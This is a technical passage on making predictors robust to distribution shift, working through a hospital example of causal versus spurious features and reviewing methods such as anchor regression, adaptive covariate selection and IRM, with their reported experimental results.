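With limited data, the weight isn't exactly zero, and many small weights can add up. With 1,000 training records and one noise feature, the weight is typically about 0.03 in either direction, which changes the error by roughly 6% if the mechanism switches on. With 100 noise features and still 1,000 records, ordinary least squares has an error of about 1.1 in the training hospitals. If all 100 mechanisms then switch on, the average error is about 1.3, and roughly one training set in six gives an error of 2 or more. Penalising large weights reduces this risk.

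The training data don't determine the weight on a feature that never varied in training. Suppose that no training hospital stamps a certain mark on its images, so $Z$ is always 0. Then $C + bZ$ makes the same predictions for every $b$. If a new hospital introduces the mark, with $Z = Y + \varepsilon_Z$, the error becomes $1 - 2b + 3b^2$, which is 1 for $b = 0$ and 6 for $b = -1$. The error at the new hospital therefore depends on the fitting procedure. A penalty on large weights sets $b$ to zero, but plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, because the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero when $Z = 0$.

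A new mechanism can also increase prediction error by changing how the hospital records the causal feature. Suppose a new bedside routine includes asking very ill patients about their exposure, and their answers add an error of variance 1 to $C$. The predictor that uses $C$ alone now has an error of 2 instead of 1, although exposure affects severity as before. Halving its weight on $C$ would reduce the error to 1.5. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, gives the best protection when a new environment may add independent measurement errors up to a given variance.

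### A new combination of familiar switches

A new hospital can also have a combination of active mechanisms that no training hospital had, even if the training data include each mechanism both on and off. Suppose $Z_1$ is active only in hospital 1 and $Z_2$ only in hospital 2. Pooled training on equal numbers of patients from each gives $(2C + Z_1 + Z_2)/3$, the same predictor that falsely looked invariant when only these two hospitals were compared. It predicts better than $C$ alone in a hospital where both mechanisms are active, but worse where neither is.

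If the training hospitals instead have both mechanisms on or both off, the pooled predictor is $0.8C + 0.2Z_1 + 0.2Z_2$. Its error is 0.48 with both on and 1.12 with both off. In a new hospital with only one on, the error is 0.72. This combination is easier because the number of active mechanisms lies between those seen in training.

Having more active mechanisms than in training can be a problem too. Take the earlier case of ten spurious features, five active in one training hospital and the other five in the second. The pooled predictor is

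$$\tfrac{2}{7}C + \tfrac{1}{7}(Z_1 + \dots + Z_{10}),$$

with an error of 0.29 in both. In a hospital with all ten active, the error triples to 0.90, even though the features there contain more information about severity than ever. The weights suit five signals, so ten of them make the predictor overestimate how far a patient is from average. The best predictor for that hospital would have an error of 0.09.

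### The worst-case argument for direct causes

Someone who doesn't know which mechanisms a new hospital will have can choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case error. In the running example, that predictor uses only $C$, with a weight of 1, and has an error of 1 in every hospital. In a hospital where every spurious mechanism is off, the spurious features are noise, so any other predictor has an error above 1. No other predictor can therefore match its worst-case error over any set of hospitals that includes this one.

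*A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves more generally that predicting with the causal function gives the lowest worst-case error if at least one possible intervention makes the features independent of the hidden influences on the outcome. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result: predicting from any invariant set of features gives the lowest worst-case error over all environments in which the outcome has the same distribution given those features.

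This argument assumes that the outcome's mechanism is the same in the new hospital, which nobody can check with training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that anyone could say anything useful about an unseen environment without such an assumption. The causal features must also mean the same thing in the new hospital's records, as the exposure questionnaire illustrates.

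The records must include all the direct causes as well, or at least the missing ones must not change. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example in which they don't:

$$Y = C + U + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = U - C + \varepsilon_X$$

All the variables on the right have variance 1, and the cause $U$ is unrecorded. $X$ isn't a cause of $Y$, but it carries information about the missing cause. A predictor fitted to these data has an error of 2 with $C$ alone and 1.5 with $X$ added. If the average of $U$ then rises by 2, the errors become 6 and 2.5, so the "causal" predictor is both less accurate and less stable. If $X$ gains extra noise of variance 4 instead, the errors are 2 and 2.5, and leaving $X$ out is better. (Zuo and Wang respond by choosing the features separately for each new environment.)

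Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which a hidden common cause shifts. In that example, ordinary least squares predicts better than the true causal coefficient, however large the shift.

### When the changes are bounded

The most common objection to causal predictors is that they guard against changes that may never happen. Suppose hospitals sometimes relax the routine but never abandon it, so $s$ stays between 0.5 and 1. The best predictor at $s = 0.5$ is $0.8C + 0.4Z$, which has an error of 0.8 there and 0.56 at $s = 1$. Its worst-case error is 0.8, and no predictor can have a lower one because none can do better at $s = 0.5$. Using $C$ alone gives an error of 1, which is needlessly cautious.

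Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for bounded changes. It penalises the part of the prediction error that a chosen variable, called the anchor, can predict. The anchor might be the hospital, for example. A larger penalty protects against larger shifts. In their main example, $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, where $H$ is a hidden cause of both $X$ and $Y$. The causal weight on $X$ is 1, and its error is 5 for any shift in $X$. Ordinary least squares gives a weight of 1.67, and its error is 3.2 with no shift and 5 at a shift of 2. Anchor regression tuned for shifts of up to about 2.2 gives a weight of 1.29, and its error rises only from 4.0 to 4.4 over that range.

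Anchor regression would not help with the switches in the running example. Flipping a switch leaves the average of every variable at zero, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the errors, and the method returns the pooled predictor for any penalty. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) points out that anchor regression protects only against shifts in averages, and proposes a method that also uses changes in variance.

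*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo et al., 2026) proposes an estimator that uses all the differences in variances and covariances between two environments. It starts at pooled least squares and moves towards a robust limit as the allowed shifts grow. At this limit, small changes to the weights no longer alter the *difference* between the two environments' errors. With the mechanism on in one hospital and off in another, the limit is $2C$. It ignores $Z$, as it should, but gives $C$ twice the right weight, so its error is 2 in both hospitals.

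This is consistent with their theory, in which the limit is causal only if each feature's average product with the causal predictor's error is the same in both environments. For $Z$ that average is 1 when the mechanism is on and 0 when it is off, so switching the mechanism violates the condition. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but it covers many environments that no setting of the switch would produce. Moderate robustness may still be useful, and Berarducci and colleagues choose the amount by cross-validation.

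Any predictor tuned to bounded changes also depends on the bound being correct. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves that such a predictor's worst-case error is never above the causal predictor's if the real changes stay within the assumed set, but can be higher if they don't. If a hospital drops the routine, $0.8C + 0.4Z$ has an error of 1.2. A developer who has seen a routine weaken but never stop would have to decide whether reducing the error by up to 0.44 is worth that risk.

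### Keeping features whose mechanisms change

A feature with a changing mechanism can still be useful for interpreting other features. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, build on this idea in a paper that first appeared in 2021. They divide the features into "stable" ones, whose own mechanisms are the same in every environment, and "mutable" ones, whose mechanisms change. Their predictors have the form

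$$E[\,Y \mid \text{some stable features},\ do(\text{all mutable features})\,].$$

Because of the $do$, the values of the mutable features say nothing about what caused them, but still count as causes of other variables.

In the running example this again gives $C$, because $Z$ affects nothing else. But suppose the records also include the number of nursing notes, $W = Y + Z + \varepsilon_W$, which rises with both severity and bedside scanning. The relation between $W$ and severity changes with the switch, because $Z$ is part of $W$. Subtracting $Z$ leaves $W - Z = Y + \varepsilon_W$ in every hospital, so Liu and colleagues' predictor is

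$$\tfrac{1}{2}(C + W - Z).$$

This predictor's error is 0.5 whether the mechanism is on, off or reversed, which is half the error of predicting from $C$ alone. The mutable feature gets a negative weight, even though it rises with severity when the mechanism is on.

Liu and colleagues prove that using every stable feature is best unless the outcome directly affects a feature that is also downstream of one of the outcome's mutable effects. $W$ is such a feature. Using all the stable features still works best in this linear example, but the paper proves that with yes-or-no variables, adding such a feature can raise the worst-case error. When the graph contains such a feature, the method therefore estimates the worst-case error for each candidate set. It trains a neural network to set the mutable features, given their causes, to values that maximize the predictor's error.

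One test of the method was to predict how well people with Alzheimer's disease function in daily life, mostly from brain region volumes. The environments were seven age groups, four for training and three for testing. The method's largest error in any test group was 0.89, compared with 1.07 for the best alternative, 1.18 for invariant causal prediction and 1.40 for ordinary training on all features. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the youngest group had only 27 patients and there were three random splits. On simulated data, the method tied with the best alternative in both settings.

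The method assumes that each mutable mechanism changed at least once in training, so it can't protect against one that was on in every training hospital. It would classify $Z$ as stable and return $(C + Z)/2$, which has an error of 1.5 once a hospital drops the routine.

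## Choosing features by the state of the new environment

A new hospital usually has features on file for many patients before it knows how any of them fare. It can use these unlabelled records to infer which spurious mechanisms are active there. In the running example with one spurious feature, exposure $C$ and the feature $Z$ have a correlation of about 0.58 where the mechanism is active and zero where it isn't. The hospital could use $(C+Z)/2$ if it finds a correlation and $C$ alone if it doesn't. If the mechanism is active in half of all hospitals, this policy has an average error of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the pooled predictor and 1 for $C$ alone. Its worst error is 1, the same as for $C$ alone. The worst-case argument for causal predictors doesn't rule out this improvement, because it applies only to predictors that use the same weights in every environment.

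### Standing in for an unrecorded cause

Dropping non-causal features is especially costly when the records lack one of the causes. Zuo and Wang study this in the example from the previous section:

$$Y = C + U + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = U - C + \varepsilon_X$$

The cause $U$ is unrecorded, and $C$, $U$ and the noise terms each have variance 1. For instance, $C$ could be exposure to an infection, $U$ frailty, and $X$ the number of visits from home carers, who see frail people more often but stay away from exposed people. The visits don't affect how severe the illness is.

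Adding exposure back to the visits gives $X + C = U + \varepsilon_X$, a noisy measurement of frailty. Half of its variance is noise, so the best estimate of $U$ is $(X+C)/2$, and the best prediction of severity is

$$C + \tfrac{1}{2}(X + C) = 1.5C + 0.5X.$$

Its error is 1.5, compared with 2 for $C$ alone. Exposure gets a weight of 1.5 rather than its causal effect of 1 because the predictor has to correct for exposure's effect on the visits.

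Suppose a new hospital records the visits less reliably, so that $\varepsilon_X$ has variance $q$. The error becomes $1.25 + q/4$, which is above 2 when $q$ is more than 3. Nobody can observe $\varepsilon_X$, but the variance of $X$ minus the variance of $C$ is $1 + q$. The hospital should therefore ignore the visits if this difference is more than 4, which it can check without knowing any outcomes.

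Other changes don't require dropping $X$. If patients' exposure varies more, both variances rise by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. If patients are frailer on average, neither variance changes, and the visits become more useful because they partly reveal the extra frailty. A search for invariant features would then find none, because the best prediction from any set of recorded features changes with average frailty.

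### Learning when to keep a feature

In practice the analyst doesn't know these equations. Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns the rule from the training environments ("covariate" is another word for feature):

1. List candidate feature sets, such as all subsets, and fit a predictor $f_z$ for each set $z$ to the pooled data.
2. For each training environment $e$, compute a summary $u_e$ of the features, such as their variances and correlations, and the average error $\hat R_e(z)$ of every predictor.
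3. Fit a rule $g$ that turns a summary into a weight $g_z(u_e)$ for each candidate set. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled records. Then predict with the set that has the largest weight, or with the weighted average of all the predictors.

With $m$ training environments, step 3 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_z g_z(u_{e_j})\,\hat R_{e_j}(z).$$

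This criterion uses the size of each error and not just which set did best, so confusing two almost equally good sets costs little.

The method doesn't need a causal graph, but an analyst who knows some of the causes can require every candidate set to include them. For data with many features, a continuous version replaces the list of sets with a weight between 0 and 1 on each feature.

The method chooses which features to use in each environment but doesn't refit their coefficients. In the running example, with equal amounts of training data from both kinds of hospital, the candidates include $C$ and the pooled predictor $(6C+2Z)/7$. Choosing correctly between them gives an average error of 0.81. This is higher than 0.75 because the method uses pooled coefficients where the mechanism is active.

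### The finite-sample guarantee

Let $S(g)$ be the expected error in a new environment when the rule $g$ sets the weights on the predictors, and let $\hat g$ be the learned rule. Zuo and Wang prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$S(\hat g) - \inf_g S(g) \;\le\; 4r_m + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}} + 2a_n + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

The left side is how much worse the learned rule is than the best rule of the kind considered. On the right, $r_m$ measures how easily such rules can fit chance differences among $m$ environments, and $B$ is the largest possible squared error of one prediction. The term $a_n$ comes from estimating the errors in each environment from only $n$ records, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far the fitting procedure falls short of the best fit to the training data.

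More records per environment reduce $a_n$, but only more environments reduce the second term. With 60 training environments and $\delta = 0.05$, that term alone is $0.32B$, so the bound is very loose for a typical collection of hospitals. The theorem also assumes that the training environments and the new one are random draws from the same population of environments. Even the best rule may be poor if the summaries lack the information needed to choose features.

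### Two changes with the same trace

A summary of unlabelled features is enough only if changes that affect the features in the same way also affect prediction in the same way. Zuo and Wang prove that this condition holds for linear models in which environments shift the averages of variables or add noise to the variables. The condition can fail when a cause is unrecorded, because that cause can be detected only through the features it affects.

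In their example, it fails if frailty itself may also become more variable. Suppose one new hospital has patients whose frailty varies more, with an extra variance of 4. Another has ordinary patients but adds noise of variance 4 to the record of visits. These are the errors of the two predictors:

| New hospital | $C$ alone | $1.5C + 0.5X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty varies more | 6 | 2.5 |
| Visits are recorded less reliably | 2 | 2.5 |

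In both hospitals, the variance of $X$ rises from 3 to 7 and its covariance with $C$ stays at −1. Since all the variables are normally distributed, the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, so no rule based on unlabelled features can keep $X$ in the first and drop it in the second. The same problem arises if the average of either $U$ or $X$ may shift.

The running example has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a hospital orders bedside scans for patients with known exposure, regardless of severity, so that $Z = C + \varepsilon'$ with noise of variance 2. Exposure and scans then have the same joint distribution as in a hospital that scans the very ill, but the error of $(C+Z)/2$ is 1.5 instead of 0.5. The correlation of 0.58 therefore identifies an active mechanism only if no hospital orders scans this way.

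Some recent methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming that only the hidden cause changes between environments, and that its relation to the proxy (a recorded variable that carries information about it) stays the same. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, allow the proxy to be crude, such as an inspector's grade that is the same for several levels of manufacturing quality. They prove that the data can still determine the best predictor for a new environment if the training environments mix the distinguishable grades in sufficiently different proportions. This requires at least as many environments as there are grades. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) gives conditions under which observing only the proxy in a new environment is enough to work out a causal effect there. Neither result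 covers a hospital where the recording of visits breaks down.

### Simulations

Zuo and Wang simulated the example with changes to average frailty, to the noise in exposure and to the noise in the visits. The reference setting had 20 training environments for each kind of change, with 100 records in each. The rule was a small decision tree that used the standard deviations of $C$ and $X$ and their correlation. These are average errors over 60 test environments and 1,000 repetitions:

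| Training setting | Adaptive selection | $C$ alone | $C$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Changes at most half as large as in the tests | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
| No changes between environments | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| Summary contains only the spread of $C$ | 2.36 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| 5 environments per kind of change, noisier outcomes | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |

Most of the improvement over $C$ alone comes from using $X$ at all. Choosing when to use it lowers the error by a further 0.18 in the reference setting.

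The method's main requirement, illustrated by the third row, is that the proxy must break in some training environment. Otherwise keeping $X$ always gives the best training results, and the method never learns to drop it. Invariance methods have the same limit when a mechanism was on in every training hospital. The training changes needn't be as severe as those in the new environments, but they should be of the same kind. For example, if carers' visits stopped depending on frailty or exposure, the variance of $X$ would *fall* from 3 to 1. A rule that had learned to drop $X$ only when its variance was high would wrongly keep it.

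Zuo and Wang also compared their method with a "contextual" predictor, in which every coefficient can vary with the summary. The contextual predictor did better in the reference setting, with an error of 1.81, because the best weight on $X$ falls gradually as the visits become noisier. But it has more to estimate, and it has to extrapolate when a new environment is unlike the training ones. With eight irrelevant features added, its error was 3.02, compared with 2.15 for adaptive selection. With no changes in training, the errors were 3.45 and 2.42, respectively.

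### Bike rentals and incomes

The first application used about 17,400 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Each of 730 days was an environment, and the features were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The second predicted the logarithm of income for about 1.66 million people from census data, with the US states and Puerto Rico as 51 environments. It had 590 feature columns, so it used the continuous version of the method, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The table gives the mean squared errors on environments held out of training:

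| Method | Bike rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all features | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Not feasible |
| Adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bike data, adaptive selection had about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had 13% less. Having four features and hundreds of training days favours letting every coefficient vary. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so it predicted the average. Tuning always favoured a weighted average of predictors over a single chosen set, so adaptive selection's gain came more from blending feature sets than from switching between them.

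The gain over anchor regression on the income data was only 0.2%. The average error varied far more than that between groups of held-out states, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with simple averages, spreads and category shares, adaptive selection still had an error of 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.1792. This was mainly because its error was 24.11 in Alaska, where least squares had an error of only 0.78. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

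Nobody knows the causal graph for either dataset, so these results can't confirm that the method works by dropping broken proxies.

### Using stable features to label the data

Other methods adapt the predictor to the new environment. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) use features with a stable relation to the outcome to learn how the unstable features relate to the outcome in the new environment. A classifier based on the stable features labels the new records, with some mistakes. A second classifier then learns to predict those labels from the unstable features, and a formula corrects for the mistakes.

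Suppose the outcome $Y$ is 0 or 1, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the shares of correct labels among true zeros and true ones. If $\hat Y$ is the label and $Z$ the unstable feature, the correction is

$$P(Y=1 \mid Z) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid Z) + a_0 - 1}{a_0 + a_1 - 1}.$$

For example, suppose a classifier that uses only the shape of a handwritten digit is right 75% of the time in both classes. In the new environment, only 10% of red digits are actually ones, but this figure is unknown. The shape classifier will label $0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 30\%$ of the red digits as ones. The formula then gives $(0.30 + 0.75 - 1)/0.5 = 0.10$, which is correct. If colour were random and the classes equally common, the formula would give 0.5, and the final prediction would ignore colour. The method can therefore adapt to a mechanism that is on, off or reversed, even if no training environment had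 it in that state.

The correction requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the outcome. This holds in the running example, where exposure gives no further information about $Z$ once severity is known. The condition fails in the hospital that scans patients because of their exposure. Labels based on exposure would match the scans there, so the method would wrongly rely on the scans. The analyst must also have identified the stable features correctly.

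Adaptation raised accuracy from about 70% to 88.1% on coloured digits with the colour association reversed, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled digits from the test environment. In a test on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it added 2 to 3 percentage points for each style.

The source of the labels matters. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that several adaptation methods did worse than pooled training on three benchmarks with spurious associations and few unlabelled records from the new environment. According to the paper, two labelling methods did poorly because spurious associations corrupted their labels and the errors then spread through training.

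Even a stable feature can mislead if the outcome becomes more or less common, since a patient with the same lung image is less likely to have pneumonia where the disease is rare. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, therefore rely on the factor by which the stable feature $C$ multiplies the odds of the outcome:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid C)\,/\,P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0 \mid C)\,/\,P(Y=0)}$$

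This factor stays the same if the outcome produces the stable feature in the same way in every environment. The method also uses the unstable features to estimate which training environments the new one resembles. On the same four styles of picture, it averaged 83.4%, compared with 81.2% for Eastwood and colleagues' method. On two larger image collections, it beat the best alternative by only 0.3 and 0.2 points.

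### Reading unlabelled examples as context

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, train a sequence model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to read earlier unlabelled examples from the same environment before each prediction. Each training sequence comes from a single environment, so the model can learn how the earlier examples relate to the next one. On handwriting data, with each writer as an environment, reading 25 earlier examples raised accuracy from 78.7% to 87.2%, compared with 79.3% for pooled training.

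Some of the reported gains do not come from adaptation. On images of possible tumours from different hospitals, the sequence model scored 92.0% with no earlier examples and 90.8% with 100, while the pooled network scored 68.6%. Eastwood and colleagues found that the methods they compared perform about equally well on this dataset when properly tuned.

The theory behind the sequence model has the same limit as feature selection. For two classes with normally distributed features, its guarantee covers a new environment only if that environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its classes swapped. Swapping the classes leaves the unlabelled features unchanged, so the model has to infer from its training which group of examples belongs to which class.

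Gupta and colleagues warn that such models might adapt towards harmful spurious associations that predict well in one environment. *Entangled by Design* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models that learn from example rows of a table rely on the wrong signal if a hidden common cause distorts those rows. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) instead adapts a trained model to unlabelled records by making it rely on causal features. This is safer if those features keep their relation to the outcome, but the model loses the benefit of any spurious mechanism that is active.

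### When a few outcomes are known

A few labelled records can resolve cases that unlabelled features can't. In the example with the same trace, an analyst could subtract exposure from severity and regress the result on $X + C$. The slope is 5/6 in the hospital where frailty varies more and 1/6 in the one with unreliable records. Twenty patients with known outcomes would be enough to tell the hospitals apart about 99% of the time.

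The number of labels needed depends on how much the choice matters. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear predictors trained on different candidate feature sets. If the best of $K$ candidates beats each of the others by at least $\Delta$ in the new environment, the number of labelled records needed to exploit this grows as

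$$\frac{\log K}{\Delta}.$$

This result assumes plenty of training data and a limited change in the features. There is also a proof that no method can do substantially better. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled records may require a number of labels that grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so a gap one tenth as large could require 100 times as many labels instead of ten times as many.

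A method can also use labelled and unlabelled records together. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) uses unlabelled records to find the directions in which the features have shifted, then refits the predictor in those directions only, using the few labelled records.

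## Controlled experiments with inserted shortcuts

The running example has linear rules and a few named features. With text or images, a predictor learns its own features, and we have no simple formula for which ones it will use. Researchers therefore insert a cue into real data, such as a word or a watermark, and control how often it agrees with the correct label in each environment. With two equally common classes, 50% agreement corresponds to an inactive mechanism, and lower agreement corresponds to a reversed one.

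### Three sources of spurious association in text

Grunenwald and colleagues compared pooled training with IRM, which looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. They used three text datasets of roughly 90,000 to 130,000 items each. The tasks were to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each source of spurious association, they built two training environments and a test set with the association reversed:

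| Source | How the cue arises | Training environments | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome produces the cue | A word such as "moon" or "sun" before every common function word depends on the label | The word names the right class in 70% and 90% of texts | The word always names a wrong class |
| Common cause | A hidden variable overwrites some labels and also chooses the inserted word | The word departs from the hidden variable in 1% and 10% of texts | The word always departs from it |
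| Selection | The dataset keeps mostly typical texts, such as helpful reviews with high star ratings | 70% and 90% of texts are typical | No text is typical |

The selection experiments create shortcuts by choosing examples rather than inserting anything into them. For news and films, the cue is text length, so a typical romance has a long description and a typical thriller has a short one.

Both methods start from DistilBERT, a small language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. Training leaves DistilBERT frozen and adjusts only a linear classifier on top of it. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the training objective and not from the size of the model. These are the accuracies on the reversed test sets, with pooled training first and IRM second:

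| Source | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome produces the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On new texts from the training environments it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it didn't use a cue that still worked there. The gain doesn't depend on the source in any simple way. With selection, for example, it was 8.0 points for news and 49.2 for films. The smallest gain came from the common-cause experiment on films, where the hidden variable overwrote fewer labels than in the other two datasets, which made the inserted word less predictive.

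The gains would be smaller if the cue were uninformative at test instead of reversed. Suppose the inserted words in the book reviews were random, so that half of the reviews had a misleading word and half a helpful one. The pooled predictor gets 11.7% of the misleading half right, so it would score at most 56% overall, even if it got every review in the helpful half right. IRM would score at least 67%, unless helpful words lowered its accuracy. If the pooled predictor did at least as well as IRM on the helpful half, IRM's advantage would be between 11 and 28 points, compared with 55.5 points when the cue is reversed.

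### What the advantage depends on

Grunenwald and colleagues tested how much a cue's reliability must differ between the training environments for IRM to reject it. They kept the average agreement at 85% and varied the gap around it, so a gap of 20 points means 75% in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM has no difference in reliability to use and behaves like pooled training. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and wider gaps tended to help more.

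Agreement can't exceed 100%, so with an average of 85% the widest possible gap is between 70% and 100%. The sweep therefore doesn't include a cue that is uninformative in one environment. Its trend suggests that such a cue would be easier to reject, but this is an extrapolation.

IRM's advantage also depends on how well the text itself predicts the label. In the experiments where the label determined the inserted word, Grunenwald and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the training texts to make the word a better predictor relative to the text. They used a separate set of runs to choose the strength of IRM's penalty. In those runs, with 25% of the texts mislabelled on the news-topic task, IRM scored 80.5% on the reversed test and pooled training scored 30.9%. With no mislabelled texts, IRM scored 73.3% and pooled training scored 80.7%. On both two-class tasks, IRM stayed ahead even without mislabelling.

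Those runs also raise doubts about the main results. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty based on accuracy under the shifted test conditions, which a developer wouldn't normally know. In the common-cause experiments, pooled training scored higher than IRM for every dataset, amount of mislabelling and penalty they tried, although they describe IRM as consistently better in the text. They don't explain why these scores differ from those in their main table, so the common-cause results are less reliable than the others.

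### Gender and actor names

Inserted words like "moon" have no connection to the task. To test a more natural cue, gender, Grunenwald and colleagues used about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Each task was to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. The text reveals gender through names and pronouns. The researchers resampled the biographies so that people had the typical gender for their profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. At test, everyone had the less typical gender for their profession.

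Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.35% for pooled training and 78.78% for IRM. The gain averaged 43.9 points for professions with similar biographies and 26.9 points for those with dissimilar ones. When the biographies are similar, gender is more useful for telling the professions apart, so pooled training relies on it more. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

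The association between gender and profession occurs naturally, but the experiment exaggerates it and mislabels 25% of the training texts. In a single run with six professions, the model trained on pooled data still scored 70.6% with gender reversed, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the gender cue.

Actor names are harder to handle because a language model may already associate them with praise or criticism. In a set of film reviews, the name Morgan Freeman replaced another actor's name in some positive reviews and Adam Sandler did so in some negative ones. This affected 5% of the reviews. The names matched the sentiment every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. These are the accuracies for pooled training and for IRM with a strong penalty:

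| Inserted name at test | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| None | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

In the middle row, which is the closest these experiments come to switching a mechanism off at deployment, pooled training was 4.3 points ahead of IRM. When the names were misleading, IRM was ahead by 9.7 points. With a penalty one tenth as strong, IRM was slightly more accurate than pooled training over all three conditions (74.5% compared with 73.9%), but misleading names still lowered its accuracy considerably.

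Even the strong penalty didn't make the classifier ignore the names. Misleading names lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points on average, but this figure combines a loss of 14.8 points on negative reviews with a gain of 5.1 points on positive ones. On positive reviews, the classifier had started to treat Adam Sandler's name as evidence of positive sentiment.

### Larger models and weaker penalties

A linear classifier on a frozen language model has limited freedom. Developers usually fine-tune the whole model, which can fit the training data much more closely. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that this weakens the usual IRM penalty. If the total training error over all environments is at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

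$$\|\nabla_w R^e\|^2 \le 2L\delta,$$

where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$, $w$ is the multiplier on the prediction, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change with $w$. A model with almost no training error therefore has almost no penalty, even if it achieved that low error by using a spurious cue. Similar environments make this more likely, since one cue can then work well in all of them.

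With a fifth of the texts mislabelled, a linear classifier can't get close to zero error, so the penalty remains effective. A fine-tuned model, however, could memorise the mislabelled texts. Yoshida and Slavakis propose a stronger penalty that exaggerates the differences between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to fully fine-tuned models.

Their experiments also do not test mechanisms that switch on and off. The cue varies in strength but is informative in every training environment, and each setting manipulates only one cue. Testing new combinations of active mechanisms would require at least two cues.

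### Two changing attributes

Earlier experiments with images did change more than one attribute. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, both coloured and rotated images of handwritten digits. The association between colour and label changed between environments. Rotation was unrelated to the label, but its angles differed between environments. These are the accuracies on an unseen environment:

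| Method | Colour changes | Rotation changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

Guessing scores 50% here, so IRM with colour alone no longer relied on colour but hadn't learned to recognise the digits either. CACM, the method Kaur and colleagues propose, requires the user to specify how each attribute relates to the label. If the label causes the colour, CACM makes its learned features independent of colour among images with the same label. If a hidden common cause links the two, it makes the features independent of colour overall. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence requirement is correct for every source of association.

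On pictures of toys under changing light, the right requirement gave an accuracy of 85.4%, while three wrong or incomplete ones gave 72.7% to 79.7%. This is consistent with Grunenwald and colleagues' finding that IRM helped with all three sources, because a method can beat pooled training without being the best available. Part of CACM's lead also comes from information about the attributes, which pooled training and IRM don't use.

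An attribute can lower accuracy even if it has no association with the label. Kaur and colleagues used a standard test with images of water birds and land birds, where the background is the spurious cue, and added weather effects to half of the training images and all of the test images. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a method handles worst, fell from 66.0% to 37.0% for pooled training and from 84.5% to 70.5% for CACM. Since the weather and the rotation are unrelated to the label, each of these experiments still has only one spurious mechanism.

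Chen and colleagues used two spurious cues in their experiments on false invariance. Each handwritten digit had a colour and an accompanying picture, both associated with its class. The strength of each association was 1 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other. At test, the researchers made the colour, the picture or both random, so these experiments do show what happens when a mechanism switches off:

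| Method | No change | Picture random | Colour random | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 93.2% | 11.9% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| IRM | 94.5% | 59.6% | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| IIB | 96.8% | 71.0% | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| IIB with Chen and colleagues' selector | 95.2% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 68.4% |

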